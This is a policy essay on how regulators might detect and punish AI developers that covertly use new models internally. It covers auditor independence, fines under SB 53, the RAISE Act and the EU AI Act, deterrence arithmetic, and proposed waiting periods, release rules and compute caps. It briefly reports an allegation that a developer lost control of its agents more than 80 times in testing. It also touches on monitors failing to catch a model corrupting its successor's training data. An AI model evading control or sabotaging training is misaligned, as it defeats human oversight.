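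For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change mattered. Measuring smoke is also easier than searching a company's computing records. The results are still a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor.

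AI evaluators already use several kinds of funding. METR relies on donations but doesn't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic has also recruited the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent work.

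That money could pay for a much larger workforce than donations can. But Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. A levy on all developers, paid into a regulator-controlled fund, would make that independence easier to maintain. New York already charges large developers to cover the costs of its new office.

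Finding qualified people is harder than finding money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team. Qualified people also move between the companies and those who oversee them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts developers to manage risks while allowing government to check their claims. Since working on that study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Californian office that receives developers' reports. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently.

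### Lessons from banks and nuclear plants

Resident inspectors at American banks and nuclear plants work for the government. They can enter without the company's agreement, and lying to them can be a crime. These powers give them a large advantage over AI evaluators, whose access depends on contracts with the companies they examine.

Working on site can weaken an inspector's judgment. Chiodo warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff may come to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally limited this risk by moving its inspectors after at most seven years at one site. AI evaluators may need to move much sooner because the companies and their models change so quickly.

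Even inspectors with legal powers can miss what a company conceals. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid spent years eating a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant, but the damage went undiscovered until workers found it in 2002. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the commission should have caught the problem but had inaccurate and incomplete information. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission, and paid $28 million.

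JPMorgan Chase had about 65 government examiners on site in 2012, when traders in its London office built up positions that eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had omitted information about the portfolio from its routine reports and that the examiners had accepted them. The examiners learned how serious the problem was from the press. Journalists had heard about the positions because other traders noticed their size, but an AI developer's internal research involves no trading partners who might notice something odd.

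The examiners at Wells Fargo had better information. In January 2010, they knew of more than 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales targets. Staff were later found to have opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The examiners' agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own conduct in 2017 and found no evidence that they had properly investigated the cause of the complaints. The agency did not fine the bank over these practices until September 2016.

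## Proving a breach and making the penalty matter

After hearing about a breach, a regulator still has to prove it, and the developer keeps its advantage in the meantime. At Wells Fargo, the delay was six years. Suppose that in the 60-day case, the developer had written the 60-day wait into its safety framework, which makes the wait binding under SB 53, and an engineer reports the forbidden work on day 14.

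### From suspicion to sanction

The regulator first needs the authority to demand records, and the EU's powers are the clearest. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three that the office can use in turn: it can demand documents, evaluate the model with access to the source code, and require changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing an information request, as The Next Web points out. The developer could still argue that the Act doesn't cover its internal model, and that dispute could easily outlast the 46 days left in the waiting period.

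SB 53 contains no specific power to demand computing records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on subpoenas to investigate OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). If the complaint is accurate, the state went to court without most of the internal records it wanted. In the 60-day case, a similar reply would leave the regulator with little evidence beyond the engineer's account.

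Someone then has to interpret the records. Christoph describes the EU unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but few independent people are qualified. When Christoph wrote in May, the EU was also considering having the office supervise AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The office could then examine both the new model and the coding agent built on it, but the same few people would have to do both.

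The next task is to prove that the work on day 3 was forbidden. Even if the code history shows that staff kept the new model's repair, the developer could reply that one repair doesn't turn a test into real work. An unclear rule would make this reply more convincing. A rule could prevent much of the argument by requiring the developer to record the purpose and result of every test, so that a missing record would itself be a breach. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't require the developer to keep logs of what its models did.

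How much a regulator must prove about what people knew depends on the charge. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework is liable even if it did not mean to, but a false statement is excused if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The EU requires intent or negligence, so the Commission could fine a developer whose managers should have checked which model their software was using but did not. Evidence of what each person knew matters most when a government wants to punish an individual.

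Finally, the developer can appeal. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it imposes a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Appeals can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, a court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its final appeal in 2024. It had meanwhile imposed a smaller fine for part of the same conduct.

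### When a breach pays

Each stage of enforcement lowers the chance that a breach ends in a penalty. Suppose a regulator has a 60% chance of noticing the breach, and then an 80% chance of succeeding at each of three further stages: obtaining the records, proving that the use was forbidden, and defending the penalty on appeal. The chance that the breach ends in a penalty is then 0.6 × 0.8³, or about 31%.

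The economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a comparison of expected gains and losses in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A simple version of his reasoning is that a breach does not pay when

p(F + L) > G.

Here p is the chance that the developer is caught, the breach is proved, and the finding survives any appeal. F is the fine, L is everything else the developer loses, such as customers and legal fees, and G is what it gains.

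Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a covert deployment and has a 30% chance of being caught. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, the fine and other losses must total more than $100 million ÷ 0.3, or about $333 million. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, they must exceed $1 billion.

A large developer could plausibly gain $100 million by breaking the rule. In the earlier example, doing so brought the next model forward by nine and a half days. If that model brings in $4 billion of revenue a year, selling it that much sooner adds about $104 million, before subtracting costs or counting any lasting lead over rivals.

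### The maximum fines

The figures below come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and the EU's Article 101. The last row uses the 30% chance of being caught and assumes the developer pays one maximum fine and loses nothing else.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
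| Who acts | Attorney general, through a civil suit | Attorney general, through a civil suit | European Commission |
| Largest gain the fine outweighs | $300,000 | $300,000, or $900,000 for a later violation | 0.9% of turnover, or €4.5 million if higher |

In the $100 million example, a single American fine is negligible. Neither state law specifies whether a breach that lasts 57 days is one violation or 57. If a court counted each day separately, the maximum would be $57 million in California and $169 million in New York, both well short of $333 million. Both penalty clauses also cover only "large" developers. A company with no sales must report serious incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

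Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The state's new office can also fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register or to correct false information in its registration, which comes to $60,000 over the whole waiting period.

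The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is large enough to matter to a developer with high turnover. A developer with about $11 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $333 million, and Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. (Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% limit to those breaches too.) For a developer with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, so a well-funded company that sells nothing would risk very little.

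### What the condition leaves out

The formula describes a developer that compares only financial gains and losses. Nobody knows p or L in advance, so a developer acts on its own estimates, which may be far too optimistic. Maximum fines are also a poor guide to actual fines, because the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

Customers or recruits may leave after a credible accusation, before anyone proves a breach, so the chance of suffering part of L is higher than p. But the people who decide to break the rule may not bear the loss. A research manager could earn a promotion for finishing the next model early, while shareholders pay the fine two years later.

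The formula also treats doubling the chance of being caught as equivalent to doubling the penalty. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than severe punishment does. Most of that evidence concerns individuals and ordinary crime, but it is still a reason to fund audits before raising fines.

The biggest difficulty is that G, the developer's gain from a breach, may be enormous. A developer that expects the winner to take everything might value a small improvement in its chances of winning at $50 billion. With a 30% chance of being caught, its losses if caught would have to exceed $167 billion to outweigh that gain, which is more than most companies could pay. No realistic fine would deter such a developer, though its staff might still refuse to break the law.

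### The successor arrives before the fine

California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. If the regulator in the 60-day case also sued 118 days after the engineer's report, it would sue on day 132. In the earlier example, the developer finishes the successor model on about day 150, so the forbidden model would have done most of its work before a judge heard any evidence.

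Imposing a fine takes even longer. The EU's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but that its early cases produced no fines in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. In the earlier example, a developer would build five generations of models in about 18 months, breaking the rule with each one.

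Delay also makes a fine less painful. If a developer can earn 20% a year on its money, a penalty that arrives after two years must be 1.44 times as large to have the same effect. The $333 million in the example becomes $480 million.

An order to stop on day 14 would be more useful than either, because the developer would have had only 11 of its 57 days of forbidden research. If the gain grows evenly over time, a developer with a 30% chance of being stopped that early would expect to gain about $76 million instead of $100 million. Fines and other losses of about $253 million would then be enough to deter it. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so California would have to seek such an order under another law.

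### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court has publicly found that a developer covertly deployed a model in breach of a rule. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the main laws are new and impose no waiting period that a developer could break.

No fine under SB 53 has become public either. In February, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). In the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect in August, but the Commission has not announced a fine against any developer of general-purpose models.

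California's 16 November suit against OpenAI is the most important case so far. It alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Barmann objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified.

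Failing to follow a published safety framework would breach SB 53, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. California probably chose them partly because they allow it to seek a court order as well as penalties. A successful suit would show that a state can control what happens inside a developer without a law written for AI. But the state accuses OpenAI of testing its models carelessly, not of secretly using them when a rule required it to wait. No court has ruled on the allegations.

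The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states was also seeking answers about the break-in. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although the model with the largest confirmed role was available only inside the company. The error is small, but a regulator enforcing a rule about internal use would have to distinguish internal use from release.

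### What ended Volkswagen's deception

Volkswagen's emissions fraud resembles covert deployment in that the company misled regulators about what its product did when nobody was testing it. From the 2009 model year, its diesel cars in the United States contained software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The deception lasted about seven years and involved some 11 million cars worldwide.

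Researchers, not regulators, found the first evidence that Volkswagen was cheating on diesel emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. Their results, published in May 2014, showed two Volkswagen models far above the limit. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, about 16 months after the university's results.

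Volkswagen confessed to cheating on emissions tests after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars until it explained their predecessors' emissions readings. The company paid more than €30 billion in fines, repairs, compensation and legal costs. Two employees went to prison in the United States, one with a seven-year sentence.

Covert internal deployment is harder to detect than Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because anyone can rent a car and drive it with a sensor attached, but outsiders have no such access to a developer's internal model. The case is more encouraging about enforcement, because Volkswagen resisted strong evidence for over a year but gave way when it risked losing the right to sell its next product.

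### Remedies that reach the gain

A penalty could include taking back what the developer gained. If the regulator recovered all of G whenever it proved a breach, the condition would become p(F + L + G) > G. In the $100 million example, the fine and other losses would then need to exceed $233 million instead of $333 million. Taking back the gain isn't enough alone, because the developer still keeps the gain in the 70% of cases where it escapes a penalty.

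Measuring the penalty in time avoids putting a price on a head start. If the developer had a 30% chance of being caught, a penalty that delayed it by more than 32 days would outweigh the nine and a half days the developer saved.

A regulator could impose that delay by barring the next model from sale. The EU can already restrict a model's availability on the market, and customers would notice if a developer ignored the ban. But this ban would leave staff free to use the model for research, and it wouldn't affect a company with no customers. A ban on internal use would address the actual gain, though the regulator would then need audits to check that the developer didn't break the rule again.

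Ordering the developer to delete models built with forbidden help would be harsher. The US Federal Trade Commission used a similar remedy in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app. The commission had accused the company of misleading its users, and required it to delete facial recognition models developed with their photos. If deleting the successor forced the developer in the earlier example to repeat 90 days of training, even an 11% chance of that order would outweigh the nine and a half days gained.

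Deletion is much harder to apply to research help than to data. Suppose the forbidden model discovered a cheaper training method on day 10. After the successor's weights were deleted, the developer's staff would still know the method and could use it in the replacement. The regulator would also have to decide which models the order covered. If the forbidden model repaired one line of code in the successor, and the successor then helped build two more models, a court might think it excessive to destroy all three. Deletion therefore suits a serious breach proved early better than a minor one that took years to prove.

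Personal liability would reach the people who decide to deploy a model covertly. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Fortune, 2026), although it concerns a public product. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a closer precedent. It requires chief executives of listed American companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison.

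A developer's chief executive could similarly certify the date staff first used each model for real work. This would give the executive a strong reason to ask which model each team was using. It could also encourage executives to stay ignorant, so the law should require them to make reasonable checks before signing. Otherwise the engineers who ran the jobs might be the only people a prosecutor could convict.

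### Governments that need the developers

A government may hesitate to use these remedies against a company it depends on. If an army or intelligence agency relies on a developer's models, an order to withdraw them would hurt the government too. In a banking precedent from 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures to prevent money laundering, and the US Justice Department did not prosecute the bank. The following year, the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

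Governments also depend on developers for information, such as this month's warning about weaknesses in cryptography. Officials who need such warnings might quietly settle a dispute over internal use, and some developers could reasonably expect them to.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Signing a contract with the Pentagon would not exempt a developer from the whole law. But if the contract required staff to use a new model immediately, it might override a waiting period in the developer's framework.

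Giving enforcement to an agency that doesn't buy AI would reduce the conflict of interest. Financial penalties and delays to the next model are also more credible threats than withdrawing a model that public services already rely on.

### Developers in several countries

A developer might train a model in one country, use it for research in another and sell it in a third. The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and the 3% limit on fines is based on worldwide turnover. The EU therefore has real leverage over American developers that want European customers, but far less over a company that keeps its model, staff and records elsewhere.

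Other governments can also retaliate. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. A large EU fine for research done entirely in California would probably provoke a similar reaction. Extradition can be an obstacle in criminal cases. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

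Regulators could prove a breach more easily if they shared evidence. New York's office is allowed to pass summaries of internal-use risk assessments to other government bodies. The equivalent clause in SB 53 covers incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention those summaries. The difference could matter in the 60-day case if the developer told one state that staff had only tested the model and told another that they were using it for research. Ziosi notes that Illinois now has a framework similar to California's, so more regulators may soon hold reports about the same models, and they may miss contradictions unless they can compare those reports.

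## Proposed waiting periods, release rules and government powers

The rule in the 60-day case is close to one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress on 30 November 2026 to adopt. Other writers would start the waiting period at a different point, make developers release a model before using it for research, or limit research computing instead. Members of Congress have also drafted three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None of these proposals had become law by early December. They differ in how much research they would delay and in how easily a regulator could detect violations.

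### Amodei's five principles

Amodei thinks federal law should require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and should limit how fast AI improves AI and how fast the frontier advances. Under the details Lifland quotes, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release. The government could block training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, provided it followed a defined administrative process.

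The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but many uses fall between that and routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Regulators would not have to decide how much automation is too much, because the rule instead sets the date when a developer can start using the model for this work.

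In the 60-day case, the developer would break this rule on day 3, when the new model starts writing code for its successor. But the sales team could use the model from day 1, and safety researchers probably could too. A regulator would therefore have to prove that staff used the new model to make a later model more capable. Computing records and the history of code changes could show this, and employees or embedded evaluators could explain what an ambiguous computing job was for.

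The word "significantly" could cause as much trouble as "extensively" does in the California and New York laws. Unless the rule sets a measurable threshold, a developer could claim that its new model is only a modest improvement, and the dispute might last longer than the waiting period.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has a similar ambiguity. Lotz reports that it covers each model that "advances the frontier", and Anthropic decides which models those are. Secretly breaking the promise to wait would count as covert internal deployment only if a law or agreement made it binding.

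### How much time a wait would buy

In the earlier example, staff need 180 days to build the successor with the old model, and the new model makes them 1.2 times as fast. If they wait W days before switching, they spend W days on work that would have taken W/1.2 days with the new model. The wait therefore delays the successor by W − W/1.2, or one-sixth of W. A 60-day wait delays it by 10 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by a little over two.

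Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain their results in the same way. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, to estimate when AI would far surpass people. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed that point by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new model.

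Lifland used the group's modelling to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones. The table gives Lifland's median delays alongside those from Gould and Bostock.

| Rule | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

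The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same group's model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions. The 60-to-90-day estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If small improvements were exempt, the delay would probably be shorter.

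Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far shorter. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stronger version, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. An agency with the discretion Amodei proposes could move towards such a rule, but his essay doesn't require it to.

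A waiting period also gives outsiders time to test the model before the developer uses it to help build a successor, and even a short wait could make a large difference. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had access to OpenAI's o1-mini for 12 days, o1-preview for six and a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven. Sixty days is five times the longest of these periods. Some testers have had longer, including about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch. The extra time is useful only if the developer gives testers the model at the start of the wait.

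### Filing a fingerprint of each checkpoint

A waiting period needs a definite starting date, and the end of training is a poor one because engineers save usable checkpoints throughout. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the period when the developer files a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its weights, with an auditor. An auditor who later examined the weights could recalculate the hash and confirm when the developer had filed it.

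Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only during long tasks or when many copies work together.

Suppose the wait is 60 days and the developer submits one checkpoint for testing 30 days before training ends and another on the last day. Staff could use the first checkpoint 30 days after training ends and the final one 60 days after. The developer therefore has a reason to submit checkpoints early. It could also keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because further training of the checkpoint's own weights wouldn't count as internal use. The proposal rejects a ban on further training because developers would submit fewer checkpoints, and because research ideas would accumulate during the ban and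 could produce a larger jump in capability when it ended.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer therefore could not avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. For example, suppose "substantially" means five points on some index and each new model gains two. No model is five points better than its predecessor, but the third is six points better than the last one that waited, so the rule applies. The proposal would also exempt models below a fixed level of capability and penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption.

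In the 60-day case, the developer would be in breach if the new model did any work on day 3 other than safety testing, whether or not that work improved the successor. Such a breach is much easier to prove than a breach of Amodei's rule. An auditor who found the model's output in the successor's code could identify the checkpoint, look up its hash and count the days. If the developer had never filed the hash, the missing entry would be further evidence. But the register lists only the checkpoints that developers choose to file, so the auditor would still need a full account of chip time to find any unfiled ones.

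Changing a single weight changes the hash, so even a small safety fix would restart the clock. The proposal makes an exception for emergencies. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had a patched model that could counter it, the auditor could authorise that checkpoint for that purpose only, and a standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. Routine fixes would still have to wait. The rule could instead let a new checkpoint inherit the clock of a "sufficiently similar" one, but regulators and developers would then argue about what counts as similar. Restarting the clock seems reasonable for the sake of a clear rule if the wait is 10 days, but a 90-day wait might lead developers to put off fixes that they ought to make.

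### Making developers release a model first

Patel would add a condition to Amodei's waiting period, letting a developer use a model to build its successor only after the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes the simpler rule that developers could use only publicly released models for internal research. Neither proposal would force a developer to release every model it trains. Patel would also let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work while American developers waited.

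Suppose the developer in the example needs six weeks to prepare its model for release. The table shows when staff could start using the model for research under each rule, and how much that would delay the successor compared with starting on the day training ended.

| Rule | Earliest research use | Delay to the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Day 14 | About 2 days |
| Brinton's release rule | Day 42 | 7 days |
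| Amodei's waiting period | Day 60 to 90 | 10 to 15 days |
| Patel's release rule | Day 132 | 22 days |

Release rules have an advantage for enforcement because release dates are public. An auditor would start with a list of permitted models and not have to judge how much better a new model was. A developer would breach the rules if it used an unreleased model for capabilities research, but the auditor would still need computing records or a witness to discover the breach.

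The rule would also have to define how closely the internal and public versions must match. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for internal research only if Fable were also available to the public. Anthropic presented Fable as a safer version of Mythos, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. If a much weaker public version could satisfy the rule, outsiders would learn little about the model doing the research.

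If the match were close, they would learn a lot. Patel expects public use to help developers find and fix flaws in their models' behaviour, alert governments to how fast AI is improving, and make it harder for one company to pull far ahead unnoticed. A waiting period alone would give these benefits only to the testers.

The main danger is misuse. Some users will keep trying to get around a model's safeguards, and one who succeeded might get help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Patel again replies that a model too risky to release to the public is too risky to use for building its successor. If a developer can't rely on its monitors to catch the model helping a stranger make a weapon, it can't rely on them to catch the model corrupting its successor's training data.

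This is right about monitoring, but it overlooks that a developer can vet a few hundred researchers and can't vet millions of customers. A developer might have an obedient model that was fairly safe for its staff to use, but no filter good enough for the public. Under a release rule, it would have a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway, because it couldn't start the research until it did. Patel wants developers to take the time they need to build safeguards, but the rule would reward them for deciding quickly that their safeguards were ready. A release rule would therefore work better if someone other than the developer decided when the safeguards were ready.

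In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, after the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them. If a release rule had been in force, the order might also have stopped Anthropic from using the models for research. This would have prevented the company from continuing to use them in private, but it would also have given officials control over its research through a decision about its customers.

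*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding a model back from the public unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the delay only widens the gap between what the company can use and what everyone else can see.

### Capping research computing

Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Capabilities research covers experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. In one illustration, it falls from 66% to 20% of the developer's computing power, and 51% goes to serving customers. A company under a cap could therefore earn money from many of the chips it moved out of research.

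Under a cap alone, the developer in the 60-day case could lawfully use its new model on day 3. It would break the rules if its total research exceeded the limit or if it classified research as something else. An auditor could detect either violation from the proposed accounts by checking both the totals and a sample of the jobs.

A cap slows research with every model, while a waiting period removes only the advantage of the newest one. This helps explain why Dean and Larsen roughly estimate a one-year delay from a 15% cap, while Gould and Bostock estimate a four-month delay from a 60-day wait. But the comparison depends on how strict each rule is. A nine-month wait might well cause more delay than a 50% cap.

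A cap can tolerate larger errors in the accounts than a waiting period can. However, an auditor enforcing a cap has to classify all of a company's research, while one enforcing a waiting period needs to follow only the newest models. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could misclassify some research without anyone intending to deceive. They recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company has not misclassified any research.

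Amodei prefers to pace frontier development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland favours caps on computing power for now. Blocking a model requires someone to judge how dangerous it is, and Lifland expects such judgments to remain contested while the science of risk assessment is immature. A cap requires only measuring computing power and deciding what it was used for. However, a developer with better AI assistants could still recover some of the lost time by making each experiment more informative.

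A government could reasonably adopt both a cap, to slow research overall, and a waiting period, to give testers time with each new model. The same logs would support both rules.

### The voluntary federal review

The US government already reviews some models before release. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for examining the national security risks of advanced models for up to 30 days. Officials presented the details to leading companies on 4 August but did not publish them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

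The process reportedly covers models that are state of the art, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning the developer does not release the weights. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count and may use classified tests to decide.

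During the review, the government would reportedly hold models in high-security environments and log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a developer's own staff would have limited use of their model while officials examined it. If so, the review would impose a partial waiting period of up to 30 days on internal use.

The review process would start too late to help in the 60-day case. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch rather than early checkpoints, so staff could have used a model for weeks before the review began. The process is also voluntary, so a developer that let its staff keep using the model would breach a duty only if it had made a binding agreement. The rules are secret, so an employee who saw this happen would struggle to tell whether it broke them.

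Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the system can't work if only technology companies know the rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" devised in private. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies. The process apparently leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most.

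Officials have also intervened outside this process. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were choosing who got access: "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't share. He thought the government's action against Fable would hurt the United States in its race with China.

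Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to President Trump, has argued against a formal licensing agency, saying it would put "sand in the gears" of AI. He also said holding the best tools back for several weeks would probably be bad for American innovation. Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, replies that companies instead face an opaque process that depends on the whims of those in power. That seems fair, since the government was already delaying releases when Krishnan spoke. Under a published rule, developers would at least know what they must do, and others could see whether they had done it.

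### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would replace this arrangement with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models and a power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a disclosure plan from ARI.

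| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside companies, civil penalties, emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | Audits, risk assessments and incident reports, but no binding safety standards |
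| ARI's disclosure plan | Proposed by ARI in October | Disclosure of how developers use AI to build new models |

A power to block a model would help against covert internal deployment only if it covered use by the developer's own staff. The ban in Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill would not cover such use, but Amodei's principles expressly include it. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally", and for mandatory independent audits.

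Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A breach would be easy to notice, because customers would be using an unapproved model. But a developer can use a model for research without releasing it, so this requirement would not affect the 60-day case. It could also give developers another reason to keep their best models internal.

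The SAFE AI Act could regulate more of what happens inside the company. Its three sponsors, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and a fuller draft by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes fines for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

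An evaluator working for the government could ask about day 3 without depending on a contract with the developer. The regulator could perhaps also impose a waiting period to limit the growth of capabilities. But early research by a well-behaved model would rarely justify an emergency order, because the danger would be neither obvious nor immediate. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a developer could build several generations of models in that time.

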